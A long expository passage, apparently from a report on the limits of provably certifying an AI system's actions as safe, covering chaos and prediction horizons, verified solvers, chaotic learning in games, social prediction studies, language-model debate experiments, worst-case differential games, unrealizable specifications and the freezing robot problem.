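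No real fluid has a starting state defined to 4,000 digits. Liao and Wang calculate that heat alone makes the temperature of a cube of air ten kilometres across fluctuate by about one part in 10^19. They ran three very precise simulations whose starting points differed by about 10^−20. The three agreed until about time 51, close to the 50 their rule predicts, and then diverged. A larger computer can extend the prediction horizon for the equations, but thermal fluctuations set a minimum δ for a real fluid.

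### How the cost depends on the horizon

Most programs that compute guaranteed enclosures are correct only if they finish, and some never finish. *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP* (2026) attributes this partly to errors that typically grow exponentially with time. In its experiments, higher-degree polynomials gave tighter enclosures, as expected, but sometimes also made the whole computation faster.

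Zhang presents an algorithm that always finishes, provided that a unique solution exists for the whole period from every point in the starting box. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the algorithm returns a collection of boxes that covers the true final set and extends beyond it by at most ε in any coordinate. To do this, it keeps cutting up the starting box until every piece is small enough. The number of pieces is at most of the order of

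(2w e^(μH) / ε)^n

Here w is the width of the starting box, H is the horizon and n is the number of variables. The rate μ bounds how fast nearby states can separate anywhere in the relevant region, so it is a worst-case counterpart of λ. The algorithm can remove as much of the artificial growth as the user wants, but when μ is positive, the bound on the computation it needs grows exponentially with the horizon.

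If the number of pieces grew as fast as the bound allows, doubling it would extend the horizon by only ln 2/(nμ). For the Lorenz equations that is about a quarter of a time unit, even if μ were as low as 0.92. The actual number can be much lower. In Zhang's tests on a predator-prey model, the algorithm needed 8 starting boxes for horizons of up to 2 time units and 12 for a horizon of 4. For the van der Pol equation, which describes an oscillating circuit, it needed 10 for a horizon of 2 and 56 for a horizon of 4.

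On the Lorenz equations, Zhang started from a box that extended 0.001 in each direction from (15, 15, 36). After one time unit, a basic method with fixed axes gave ranges of up to ±228, several times larger than the region the solutions move in. Two established solvers, CAPD and VNODE-LP, and the new algorithm all gave about ±0.04. By time 4 both established solvers had failed, while the new algorithm still gave ranges of about ±0.1 and took four seconds. The prototype uses ordinary machine arithmetic, so its results are not yet fully rigorous.

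These tests show that better software can still tighten the bounds considerably at short horizons. But the algorithm is guaranteed only to stay within ε of the true set, which may itself be large. Once the true set spans the whole region in which the solutions move, we learn no more about the system's state from a very tight cover than from a loose one.

### Many variables and sudden events

The exponent n in Zhang's bound is 3 for the Lorenz equations, but it would be at least 80 in a model of the 80 households near the warehouse. Cutting each household's range in half once would produce 2^80 pieces, or about 10^24. Zhang also offers a version that covers only the boundary of the reachable set, which has one dimension fewer, so with 80 households the exponent would fall to 79. This version was faster in several two-variable tests but slower on the Lorenz equations at time 4, where it took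 about 13 seconds instead of four seconds.

Methods that follow a single set scale better to many variables. Using Lohner's axes would take on the order of 80³, or about half a million, operations per step. A Taylor model of degree three would need up to 91,881 coefficients for each household, which is a lot but not impossible. These methods suit households whose behaviour changes smoothly and not too sharply. Where the dynamics bend the set strongly, the analyst may still have to split it. Neumaier doubted that Taylor models delay the exponential growth of work with dimension by much, at least in optimisation problems.

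Discrete events force the analyst to split the reachable set even in a model with a single variable. Suppose a bank defaults when its capital falls below zero, and the reachable set for its capital runs from −$1 million to $3 million. Solvent and defaulted banks follow different rules, so the software has to cut the set at zero and track both parts.

The horizon formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that differences grow smoothly. Two possible states of the bank may differ by a dollar today, yet tomorrow the bank is trading in one and being liquidated in the other. Better measurement helps only if it puts the whole reachable set on one side of the threshold at zero, which removes all uncertainty about the default. If the set still includes zero, both outcomes remain possible even with a measurement 1,000 times better.

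Ten banks in this position produce up to 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of defaults. A council that holds one uncertain vote a month produces up to 4,096 histories in a year and more than a million in 20 months. Many of these may be impossible because the events are connected, but the verifier must prove that before discarding them. Switching between rules can even make verification impossible for any algorithm, as in the three-variable systems that Chen and Sankaranarayanan mention.

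To limit the number of branches, the software can merge them into one set, but this again adds states that the system can't reach. If a vote will set a tax at either 20 or 30 per cent, the smallest interval that contains both results also contains 25 per cent, which the vote can't produce. The verifier must then prove that an action is safe at 25 per cent too, and if it can't, the gatekeeper may block the action even though it is safe at both 20 and 30 per cent.

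## How sensitive social systems are, in models and in data

The horizon formula requires a Lyapunov exponent, but nobody has equations for a society from which to calculate one. Researchers have instead looked for sensitivity in simple models of people learning to play games, in experiments that run the same social process several times, and recently in groups of language models that talk to one another. They have found a great deal of unpredictability, but much less that is clearly chaos. A verifier can reduce some kinds of unpredictability more easily than others.

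### Learning to play rock-paper-scissors

Game theorists often predict behaviour by finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. If players reliably learned to play this equilibrium, a verifier could start with a wide set of possible strategies, and the set would shrink over time.

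One standard model of learning is *replicator dynamics*. A player chooses move i with probability x_i, which changes at the rate

x_i′ = x_i × (payoff of move i − the player's average payoff)

so moves that do better than average become more common. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, let two players learn this way in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a tie earns one player a bonus at the other's expense. Without the bonus, the players' strategies circle the equilibrium in a regular pattern. With it, some starting strategies still lead to regular paths, but others lead to chaos. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) quotes their claim that this was the first demonstration of chaos in learning a basic two-person game.

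To see how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves. Some pairs of players settled down, some cycled and others behaved chaotically. Chaos appeared mainly where one player's gains tended to be the other's losses and both players had long memories. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis and found that, for complicated games, the range of learning parameters at which play settles down shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even with two players and two moves each.

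Random payoffs may exaggerate the problem, because many real games have a structure that helps people coordinate. For example, drivers who all want to avoid collisions soon agree on a side of the road. But a gatekeeper for an AI that operates among traders or political campaigns would face many players with opposed interests, and these models are least likely to reach a stable state under those conditions.

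### A set of starting points that keeps growing

A simulation can suggest chaos without proving it. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, prove that chaos occurs in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Their players use *multiplicative weights*, a version of replicator dynamics that updates in discrete steps. Each player tracks how much each move would have earned so far, and the probability of playing a move rises exponentially with that total. The step size, ε, sets how strongly players react to these totals.

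Their simplest example is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Let P be the first player's score for heads minus the score for tails, multiplied by ε, and let Q be the same quantity for the second player. If the players show heads with probabilities p and q, each round changes the scores by

P → P + 2ε(2q − 1)
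Q → Q − 2ε(2p − 1)

Now take a small patch of possible values of P and Q. Cheung and Piliouras track its volume, which here is an area. Each round multiplies the area by

1 + 16ε² p(1 − p) q(1 − q)

This is greater than 1 whenever both players sometimes show each side. With ε at 0.1, a patch near the equilibrium grows by 1 per cent a round and doubles in about 70 rounds. With ε at 0.01, doubling takes about 6,900 rounds, so a verifier with a short horizon might detect little growth if players learn cautiously.

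Cheung and Piliouras prove that the volume grows exponentially in every two-player zero-sum game except trivial ones, in which each player has a move that is always best. They extend the result to many related learning rules, players who use different rules, and networks of many players. The growth comes from learning in discrete steps. In continuous time, replicator dynamics preserve volume in suitable coordinates, but a set can still stretch into a long, folded thread, as happens in the chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors. A box around the thread may then cover most of the space.

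The proof applies only to volume in the space of scores, and only while every move keeps at least some minimum probability. Scores can change by only a limited amount each round, so the volume can't grow faster than a power of time. Exponential growth would eventually exceed that limit, so some starting points must lead to strategies where a player almost never uses one of the moves. Volume grows more slowly under such strategies. In matching pennies with ε at 0.1, the volume's multiplier per round falls from 1.01 at equilibrium to about 1.0013 when both players show heads nine times in ten.

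The players' average behaviour can still converge to the equilibrium. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes. A certificate might hold for the average position but not for next year's policy.

Other ways of learning are less prone to chaos. In congestion games, where players choose among routes that slow down as they fill up, Cheung and Piliouras cite work showing that multiplicative weights reaches equilibrium when players adjust in very small steps but becomes chaotic with larger ones. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that memory loss can prevent chaos in such games. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) added mistakes to three models of learning and found that they sometimes control the chaos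 and lead players to equilibrium, although the replicator-mutator equation also has chaotic solutions.

Nobody knows whether people learn by any of these rules. Cheung and Piliouras say that only careful behavioural studies could establish this, and that if people do reach equilibrium in zero-sum games, they can't simply be following rules like multiplicative weights. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* adds that players would probably change how they learn as the game went on. This doubt doesn't help a verifier much, because if the world model leaves people's learning rule open, a sound set has to cover the chaotic rules as well as the non-chaotic ones.

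### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Chaos limits how far ahead a bound remains informative, but for some games no algorithm can tell whether the players will ever reach a given set of strategies. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves this for replicator dynamics, a *no-regret* learning rule. Such rules do about as well in the long run as the best single move would have done in hindsight.

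The proof builds a game that works as a computer. A *Turing machine* is a simple abstract computer that can run any program, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually halt. Andrade and colleagues start from earlier work on fluids, which contains a system of polynomial equations on a 17-dimensional sphere that can imitate any Turing machine. They then

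1. extend the equations to the surrounding 18-dimensional space, so that every path other than the one that stays at the centre is drawn toward the sphere,
2. shift the sphere until all its coordinates are positive, as the next step requires, and
3. embed the result exactly in the replicator dynamics of a game with a single table of payoffs.

The starting strategy encodes a program and its input. The strategies enter a particular region if and only if the program halts with a particular output. No algorithm can always determine whether they will enter the region, because that would solve the halting problem. Whether play ever reaches an equilibrium is also undecidable in general.

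These games are enormous, with up to about 10^17 moves by the proof's bound, though Andrade and colleagues think the bound is loose. They stress that the question may well be decidable for a specific game. They show only that multiplicative weights, which works in discrete steps, can imitate computations of limited length. Whether it can imitate every Turing machine is unknown, because the error in copying the continuous system can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

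The theorem implies that any sound verifier of guarantees with no end date must leave some safe games uncertified. It does not rule out bounds over a fixed horizon, such as those from Zhang's algorithm. In practice, chaos may be the more serious problem. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras had earlier built a much simpler game whose players' strategies follow solutions of the Lorenz equations, and a verifier for it would be limited to the same short horizons as before.

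### Running the same history several times

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that came unusually close to rerunning history with real people. The website Music Lab let 14,341 visitors listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest went at random into one of eight separate worlds, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

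The songs most popular with visitors who saw no download counts rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the least popular rarely did well. For the rest, almost any result was possible. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among the visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which made social influence stronger. The gap between hits and flops grew, and so did the differences between worlds.

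Each world works like one simulation of the same market, so the reachable set for "Lockdown" must include both rank 1 and rank 40. A certificate that put the song in the top ten would have been false, and widening it to all 48 ranks would have made it vacuous.

This is amplification, but not necessarily chaos. Different people visited each world, in a different order, and the download counters gave an advantage to the songs that early visitors chose. Even with perfect knowledge of how download counts influence listeners, a verifier would have to allow for every plausible sequence of visitors.

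### Predicting lives, links and epidemics

The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), tested how well researchers could predict individual lives. The 160 teams received data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine. They also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. These outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted.

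The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 would be perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than when predicting the average. The best machine-learning models did little better than a simple regression with four variables. The teams also tended to mispredict the same families, which suggests that the choice of algorithm was not the main problem.

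However, R² averages over errors, while a worst-case bound depends on the largest error, so R² does not measure the width of a reachable set. A model could predict evictions well on average and still miss a family that loses its home after an unexpected illness. Unless the data rule out eviction for a family, a sound set has to contain both eviction and no eviction. Poor predictions can also be harmless if every possible outcome is acceptable.

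In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the error in predicting online cascades that comes from modellers' ignorance from the error that is unavoidable. They predicted how widely links would spread on Twitter, using data on the content, the user and the user's past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variation in cascade size. They then simulated cascades on an artificial network, where they could control how much the predictor knew. Prediction could be much better than on Twitter, but only if all the links were about equally infectious and the predictor knew how infectious they were. Small errors in that knowledge, or slight variation in infectiousness among links, considerably lowered the best achievable accuracy.

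A simple epidemic model can be just as hard to forecast. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, fitted one to Spain's first wave of COVID-19. People in the model move in and out of confinement, and lockdown ends the growth only if confinement passes a threshold. Even after the growth in new infections had begun to slow, the data were not enough to determine when infections would peak, or whether the measures were strong enough to make them peak at all. The model's possible futures stayed close together briefly and then spread out very quickly. The same thing happened with error-free artificial data.

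Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody stayed at home. If 32 per cent of people are out, each case leads to 0.96 new ones, and if 35 per cent are out, it leads to 1.05. After 20 rounds of infection, new cases have fallen by more than half in the first scenario and risen 2.7-fold in the second. Early in a lockdown, the data may fit both scenarios. The epidemic can magnify a small uncertainty as effectively as a chaotic system would, but only until it burns out, so it isn't chaotic.

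### Whether any of this is chaos

Economists have searched for chaos in real data since the 1980s. William Barnett and Ping Chen reported finding it in measures of the American money supply in a 1988 paper, but James Ramsey, Chera Sayers and Philip Rothman reanalysed such claims in 1990 and attributed them to small samples. *Is There Chaos in the World Economy?* (Shintani and Linton, 2003) estimated Lyapunov exponents for the output of industrial countries and found little support for chaos.

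Chaos is hard to detect partly because of the limits of the tests. In *A single-blind controlled competition among tests for nonlinearity and chaos*, Barnett, Gallant and colleagues (1997) sent ten artificial data series to experts in five leading tests without saying where the series came from. The tests differed in what they could detect, and most looked for nonlinearity, which can occur without chaos. Real series are also short. By a rule of thumb from the physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle, N observations can't reveal an attractor (the set of states in which a system ends up) with more than about 2 log₁₀ N dimensions. Fifty years of quarterly data give 200 observations, so the limit is about 4.6 dimensions.

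Most economic tests for chaos look only for chaos with a few dimensions. The chaos that Galla and Farmer found in complicated games has many, and is hard to distinguish from randomness. Negative results from these tests are therefore evidence against a simple hidden rule behind the economy, such as a logistic map for output, but they provide little evidence about chaos among thousands of competing firms.

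Worst-case bounds can be more useful in models of opinion. In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a lasting pull toward each person's initial opinion. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, note that in both models opinions always stay within the *convex hull* of the initial ones, which for a single number is the range from the lowest to the highest. If council members start by favouring taxes of 20, 24 and 30 per cent, none of them will ever favour 31 in either model. A verifier can certify this without knowing who listens to whom.

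Opinions can be sensitive even inside that range. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, people average only opinions close enough to their own. Suppose the council members start at 20, 24 and 28 per cent and listen to anyone within four points. After two rounds, all three favour 24 per cent. If the third member starts at 28.1 instead, nobody else is within four points, so this member stays at 28.1 while the other two meet at 22. Changing the third member's starting opinion by a tenth of a point has moved their final position by more than four points. That position is still inside the hull, so the certificate remains useful if every tax between 20 and 28.1 per cent is acceptable.

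### Which kinds of uncertainty widen a sound set

A social system can be hard to predict because of chance events or missing data, even without chaos. A scientist explaining the errors needs to distinguish these causes, but all of them can widen a sound set. They differ mainly in where they enter the proof and in how much improved data would help.

| Cause | How it affects the proof | Whether better data help |
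|---|---|---|
| Chaos | The set of starting states spreads as time passes | Slightly, because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision |
| Chance events | The disturbance set adds new uncertainty at every step | They can show typical sizes but not exclude rare shocks |
| Missing or faulty data | The starting set is wider, or an omitted cause becomes a disturbance | Often, if someone can measure what is missing |
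| Thresholds | The set splits and the parts move away from each other | Only if they place the whole set on one side |
| Undecidability | The set is no wider, but no method can certify every safe case | No |

Chance events widen the range of possible outcomes most when the system also amplifies differences. Suppose a quantity starts at exactly 0, and each step multiplies it by a and then adds a shock between −1 and 1. If a is 0.5, old shocks fade and the quantity always stays between −2 and 2. If a is 1, as for a warehouse with a fixed order, the range after ten steps is −10 to 10. If a is 2, it is −1,023 to 1,023. With more steps, the second and third ranges would keep growing, even though the starting point was exact and the shocks never got larger.

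A society probably contains all three kinds of behaviour. Habits pull many people back toward what they usually do, while hits, panics and epidemics amplify small differences for a time. A verifier that could prove where the first kind dominates would not need to determine whether the society as a whole is chaotic. The prediction experiments do not prove this, because they measure errors but not how an error today affects the state tomorrow.

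### Groups of language models

Researchers can rerun a debate among language models exactly, or with one word changed, which is impossible with people. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy problems for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent made an argument and divided its support among three options.

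In one set of runs, Shimao and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and removed all randomness, so repeated runs were identical. They presented each problem in 20 versions with the same facts and options. Ten were rephrasings and nine differed from the original only in formatting. The committees' average preferences still tended to drift apart, and the final recommendation often changed. When the agents judged the problem once, without discussion, the recommendation usually depended less on the wording. Debate therefore magnified a sensitivity the individual agents already had.

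Shimao and colleagues also tested commercial models, measuring how far supposedly identical runs drifted apart without any change in wording. For one health problem, the distance grew by about 2 per cent a round when the agents were copies of one model without assigned roles, and by nearly 10 per cent when they were different models. Over the 17 rounds that the fit covers, these rates would multiply the distance by about 1.5 and 5, which is much slower growth than in the logistic map. When agents could see only the last three arguments instead of the last 15, the runs diverged more slowly in all four problems on which they tried this.

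*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) follows pairs of nearly identical trajectories in feedback loops around single models. It reports chaos over large parts of the settings tested in three model families, but rounding error caused false positives in some early runs. Starting the two trajectories closer together helps distinguish chaos from rounding error, because a real Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which the trajectories diverge) stays the same, while one that comes from rounding error gets larger.

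The opinion models suggest that the convex hull of the agents' initial opinions is a simple sound bound for such groups. Pokharel and Dantu tested this bound on medical diagnosis. Three copies of a model each assigned probabilities to possible diseases, then revised them five times after seeing one other agent's answer. With Llama-3.1-70B, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest initial value in 77 per cent of runs. In one run it rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The same happened in 23 per cent of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27 per cent with gpt-oss-20b, so the hull is not a sound bound for any of the three models.

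To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu suppose that each agent has a hidden "anchor", an opinion toward which it keeps drifting whatever the others say, and they estimate the anchors from the debates. Final opinions lay within the hull of these anchors in 74 per cent of runs for Llama and Qwen and 60 per cent for gpt-oss. This doesn't give a verifier a certificate either, because a quarter or more of the runs ended outside the hull and the anchors were known only after the debates. The anchors clearly improved predictions of new runs only for Llama. For gpt-oss, predictions using the anchors were worse than those of the simpler opinion models.

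*Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* (Khan and Dey, 2026) estimates from recorded debates how fast the slowest disagreement dies out, and uses that rate to calculate a deadline for agreement. The debates were simulations of a simple mathematical model in which agents give more weight to opinions similar to their own, not conversations between language models. The deadline held in 23 of 24 configurations and was typically about twice as long as necessary. A certificate learned from 15 debates also held in all 60 new ones. These results are encouraging as forecasts, but one failure in 24 means that the method is not sound in the sense a gatekeeper needs.

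In experiments with actual models, agents reach agreement only some of the time. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents tried to settle on shared conventions. The median run was down to three or fewer conventions within about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs reached a single one. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) gave agents different personalities and found that whether a population converged depended on its mix. Populations can also agree on false claims. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated up to 10,000 agents, and populations of four of the eight models it tested confidently adopted such claims. Classical averaging predicted single steps reasonably well but got the final outcome wrong. This is a problem for a verifier that checks its world model one step at a time, because the model could pass those checks and still predict the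 wrong outcome.

Testing each agent alone would not have revealed all of this behaviour. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, let one copy of GPT-2 send messages to another. One category of output made up about 4 per cent of a copy's rounds when it ran alone and about 25 per cent when it received the messages, although the sender rarely produced such output. In another test, reversing the order of five messages changed the answers. GPT-2 is a tiny model from 2019 with no safety training, so this particular behaviour may not occur in current models.

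None of these results transfers directly to people. Copies of one model share the same training, so they may share errors that a human group would not. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* cites findings that language models are poor at simulating how people update their beliefs. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites findings that agents drift toward biases built into the model. It also mentions one human-like pattern, in which a committed minority tips the whole group. The experiments are better evidence that repeated discussion can amplify small differences than that it does so in a parliament or a jury.

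In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and language-model agents work out shared descriptions in repeated pairings. Groups with few agents converged on conventions led by people, groups with an intermediate share had trouble converging, and groups with many agents converged on more abstract conventions led by the agents. A bound estimated from all-human groups could therefore fail as agents joined, even if the people learned exactly as before.

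## Worst-case opponents and the loss of every permitted action

Households that empty a warehouse in a panic are only trying to stock up, but a saboteur wants it empty and decides what to buy by watching what the manager orders. Mathematicians treat the contest between manager and saboteur as a *differential game*, in which two players with opposed aims steer the same system. According to *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation* (2018), Rufus Isaacs began the theory of differential games in the early 1950s while studying military pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation.

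Engineers use the same mathematics when nobody opposes them. A gust of wind does not react to a pilot, but every course the pilot could choose has a worst possible gust, and a worst-case proof has to cover it. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) therefore model disturbances as an adversary in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. A bound that covers every demand from 0 to 80 units already holds against a saboteur who can push demand no higher than 80. The saboteur's intentions matter because they make the worst case much more likely.

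### The robust safe set

A state belongs to the *robust safe set* if some policy keeps the system safe from there forever, whatever the opponent does. At every step the controller needs an action that works for every reply, and "works" means that the next state again offers such an action. An analyst can find these states by starting with all the safe ones, S(0), and repeatedly discarding those where the controller has no such action:

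S(k+1) = { x in S(k) : for some u, for every d, the next state is in S(k) }

Here u is the controller's action and d is the opponent's reply. S(k) contains the states from which the controller can guarantee k more steps of safety. In the warehouse, with orders of 0 to 20 units and demand of 8 to 12, every stock level from 0 to 100 stays in S(k) for every k. If demand can reach 30, the rounds repeat the earlier backward calculation, and no stock level remains after nine rounds.

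When the state moves continuously, an equation replaces the rounds. Let g(x) be a safety margin, positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. Let V(x, t) be the margin that the controller can guarantee at the end of the horizon, T, if the state is x at time t. Bansal and colleagues compute V from the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation*:

∂V/∂t + max_u min_d [ ∇V · f(x, u, d) ] = 0,  with V(x, T) = g(x)

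The function f gives the state's rate of change, and ∇V points in the direction in which the guaranteed margin grows fastest. Their product in the brackets is the rate at which the state's movement increases the guaranteed margin. The controller chooses u to maximize this rate, knowing that the opponent will then choose d to minimize it. To guarantee safety at every moment up to T, and not only at T, a solver uses a variant that never lets V exceed the margin at the current state.

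Bansal and colleagues call the states where V is negative the effective unsafe set. Nothing has gone wrong in these states yet, but the opponent can force a failure. Solvers usually compute V on a grid, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each of the 80 households near the warehouse, the grid would have 10^160 points.

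### A game that one number describes

A game with a single state variable needs no grid. Suppose the state moves at the rate

x′ = u + d

The controller can push in either direction with a strength of at most 1, and the opponent with at most D. The system is safe while x lies between −10 and 10. The controller does best by pushing toward 0 and the opponent by pushing away from it, so the margin, 10 − |x|, changes at the rate 1 − D.

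If D is 0.8, the controller can move the state inward even from the edge, so it can hold the whole zone forever. If D is 1.2, the margin shrinks by 0.2 per time unit wherever the state is. With H time units to go, the guaranteed margin is

V = 10 − |x| − 0.2H

From the centre, this reaches zero when H is 50, so the controller can guarantee safety for 50 time units. From x = 5, it can guarantee safety for 25 time units. It cannot guarantee permanent safety from any state, so the robust safe set is empty.

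| Opponent's strength, D | Robust safe set | Guaranteed safe time from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | The whole zone | Forever |
| 1.0 | The whole zone | Forever |
| 1.01 | Empty | 1,000 time units |
| 1.2 | Empty | 50 time units |
| 2.0 | Empty | 10 time units |

Raising D from 1.0 to 1.01 removes every state from the robust safe set, although the controller could still keep the system safe for a very long time. A gatekeeper that requires permanent safety would go from permitting many actions to permitting none. Making the safe zone ten times as wide would extend the guarantee at D = 1.2 to 500 time units, but the robust safe set would still be empty.

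An engineer may know D for a motor to within 1 per cent, but nobody knows the strength of a political campaign or a speculative attack that precisely. An analyst who raises the estimate slightly for safety may cross the threshold without realising it.

### Who moves first, and what each side knows

Who moves first doesn't matter in this game, because each side's best push is the same whatever the other does. The maximum over u of the minimum over d therefore equals the minimum over d of the maximum over u. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) calls this equality the Isaacs condition and assumes it.

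The condition fails if the state moves at the rate u × d, where each player can choose only +1 or −1, as in matching pennies. An opponent who sees the controller's choice can always send the state outward, so a state that starts at the centre stays safe for only 10 time units and the robust safe set is empty. If the controller sees the opponent's choice first, it can keep the state in the zone forever from any starting point, even though both players have the same options as before.

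Reachability analysts usually give the opponent the advantage. In Bansal and colleagues' version, the opponent can respond instantly to the controller's current action but not to future ones. When the controller wants to reach a goal, *An Improved Level Set Method for Reachability Problems in Differential Games* (2021) gives the same advantage to the player trying to stop it. Assuming this advantage is the cautious choice when nobody knows how fast an opponent can react. In matching pennies, the controller could improve its odds by tossing a coin to hide its next move, but a proof without probabilities must still cover the case in which the opponent guesses right every time.

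The controller may also not know the state of the game. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) describe a game between an AI system and a person whose beliefs and intentions the AI cannot observe. They therefore define the robust safe set over the AI's internal picture of the situation. A picture belongs to the set if some AI policy avoids failure for every human behaviour that the picture allows.

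In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. If the chatbot says to put a bowl in the microwave, the child may choose a metal one, so it should specify a microwave-safe bowl. That answer is safe only if the model of the child's behaviour excludes ignoring the advice and using the metal bowl. Designers can choose how much behaviour the model allows, from only what a reasonable person might do to every possible action. If it allows every possible action, no answer about the microwave would count as safe.

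### Specifications that no program can meet

Computer scientists face the same problem in *reactive synthesis*, in which software builds a program from a specification of how the program should respond to its inputs. The program has to meet the specification whatever inputs arrive. If no program can, the specification is *unrealizable*, and the environment that supplies the inputs has a *counter-strategy*. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes a counter-strategy as a way of reacting to the program's outputs that forces a violation.

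Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example simplified from a real hardware design. A user can send the signals "request" and "cancel", and the program can reply with "grant". The specification has two rules:

1. The program must eventually grant every request, at the next step or later.
2. After any step with a cancel or a grant, the program must not grant anything in the next step.

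A user can defeat every program by sending "cancel" at every step and making at least one request. The first rule then requires a grant after the request, so a program that never grants anything fails, but the second rule forbids every grant after the first step.

If the user never cancels, a program can satisfy both rules by granting at every other step. The rules become impossible to satisfy together only because the program must satisfy them for every sequence of inputs. A bank would have the same difficulty if it had to pay every withdrawal eventually but suspend payments for a day after each fraud alert, because one malicious customer could raise an alert every day.

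*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes a specification that is unrealizable because the environment, acting as the opponent, can withhold a signal forever. It also describes *unrealizable cores*, which are parts of a specification that no program can meet even when the other parts are removed. A designer can use a core to see which rules to reconsider. The designer can instead assume limits on what the environment does, which can make an unrealizable specification realizable, as *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) notes.

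The order of moves also matters. A program that must copy its input within the same step can do so only if it reads before it writes. Chatterjee and colleagues found that one assumption about the user was too weak for a program that writes first, but a slightly stronger one, which applied only from the step after the request, was enough.

### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*, which occurs when a crowd becomes so complex that a robot's planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours.

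A planner that allowed for every possible movement would freeze almost at once. After two seconds, a person who can walk at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle of 28 square metres. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) later tested a robot in a cafeteria area of only 20 square metres. The robot needed at least 20 seconds to cross it at 0.3 metres per second, the highest speed he considered safe in a dense crowd. People walk faster than this robot, so its contest with a determined pursuer resembles the game with D above 1.

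The planners that Trautman set out to improve were less strict. They predicted probabilities for each person's path, but the predictions spread out quickly for times further in the future. Other researchers had tried to keep them narrow with better models of how individuals walk. Trautman argues that better models cannot solve the problem. Each person takes up floor space, so a dense enough crowd walking shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap for the robot, even with exact knowledge of every future path.

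Humans get through because other people make room for them. Trautman therefore predicted the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together. His model starts with a separate prediction for each, then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − α exp(−r² / 2h²)

Here r is the distance between the two, h sets the safety distance, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place and about 0.99 when they are 3h apart. The most likely combinations are then those in which everyone avoids everyone else, and the robot follows its own part of the most likely one.

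Trautman rejected a simpler model in which people give way to whatever path the robot chooses, because that model would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. His joint model assumes that people will cooperate but gives more weight to what the robot observes, so the robot goes around someone who keeps walking straight at it.

He first tried the method on video of crowds outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten scenes, the planner had the same start and destination as a real pedestrian. Its paths averaged 370 pixels, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that did not account for cooperation. The non-cooperative planner took a longer path than the cooperative one in all ten scenes. But the people in the video were making room for the real pedestrian and could not react to a robot, so the comparison favoured any planner that predicted a gap there.

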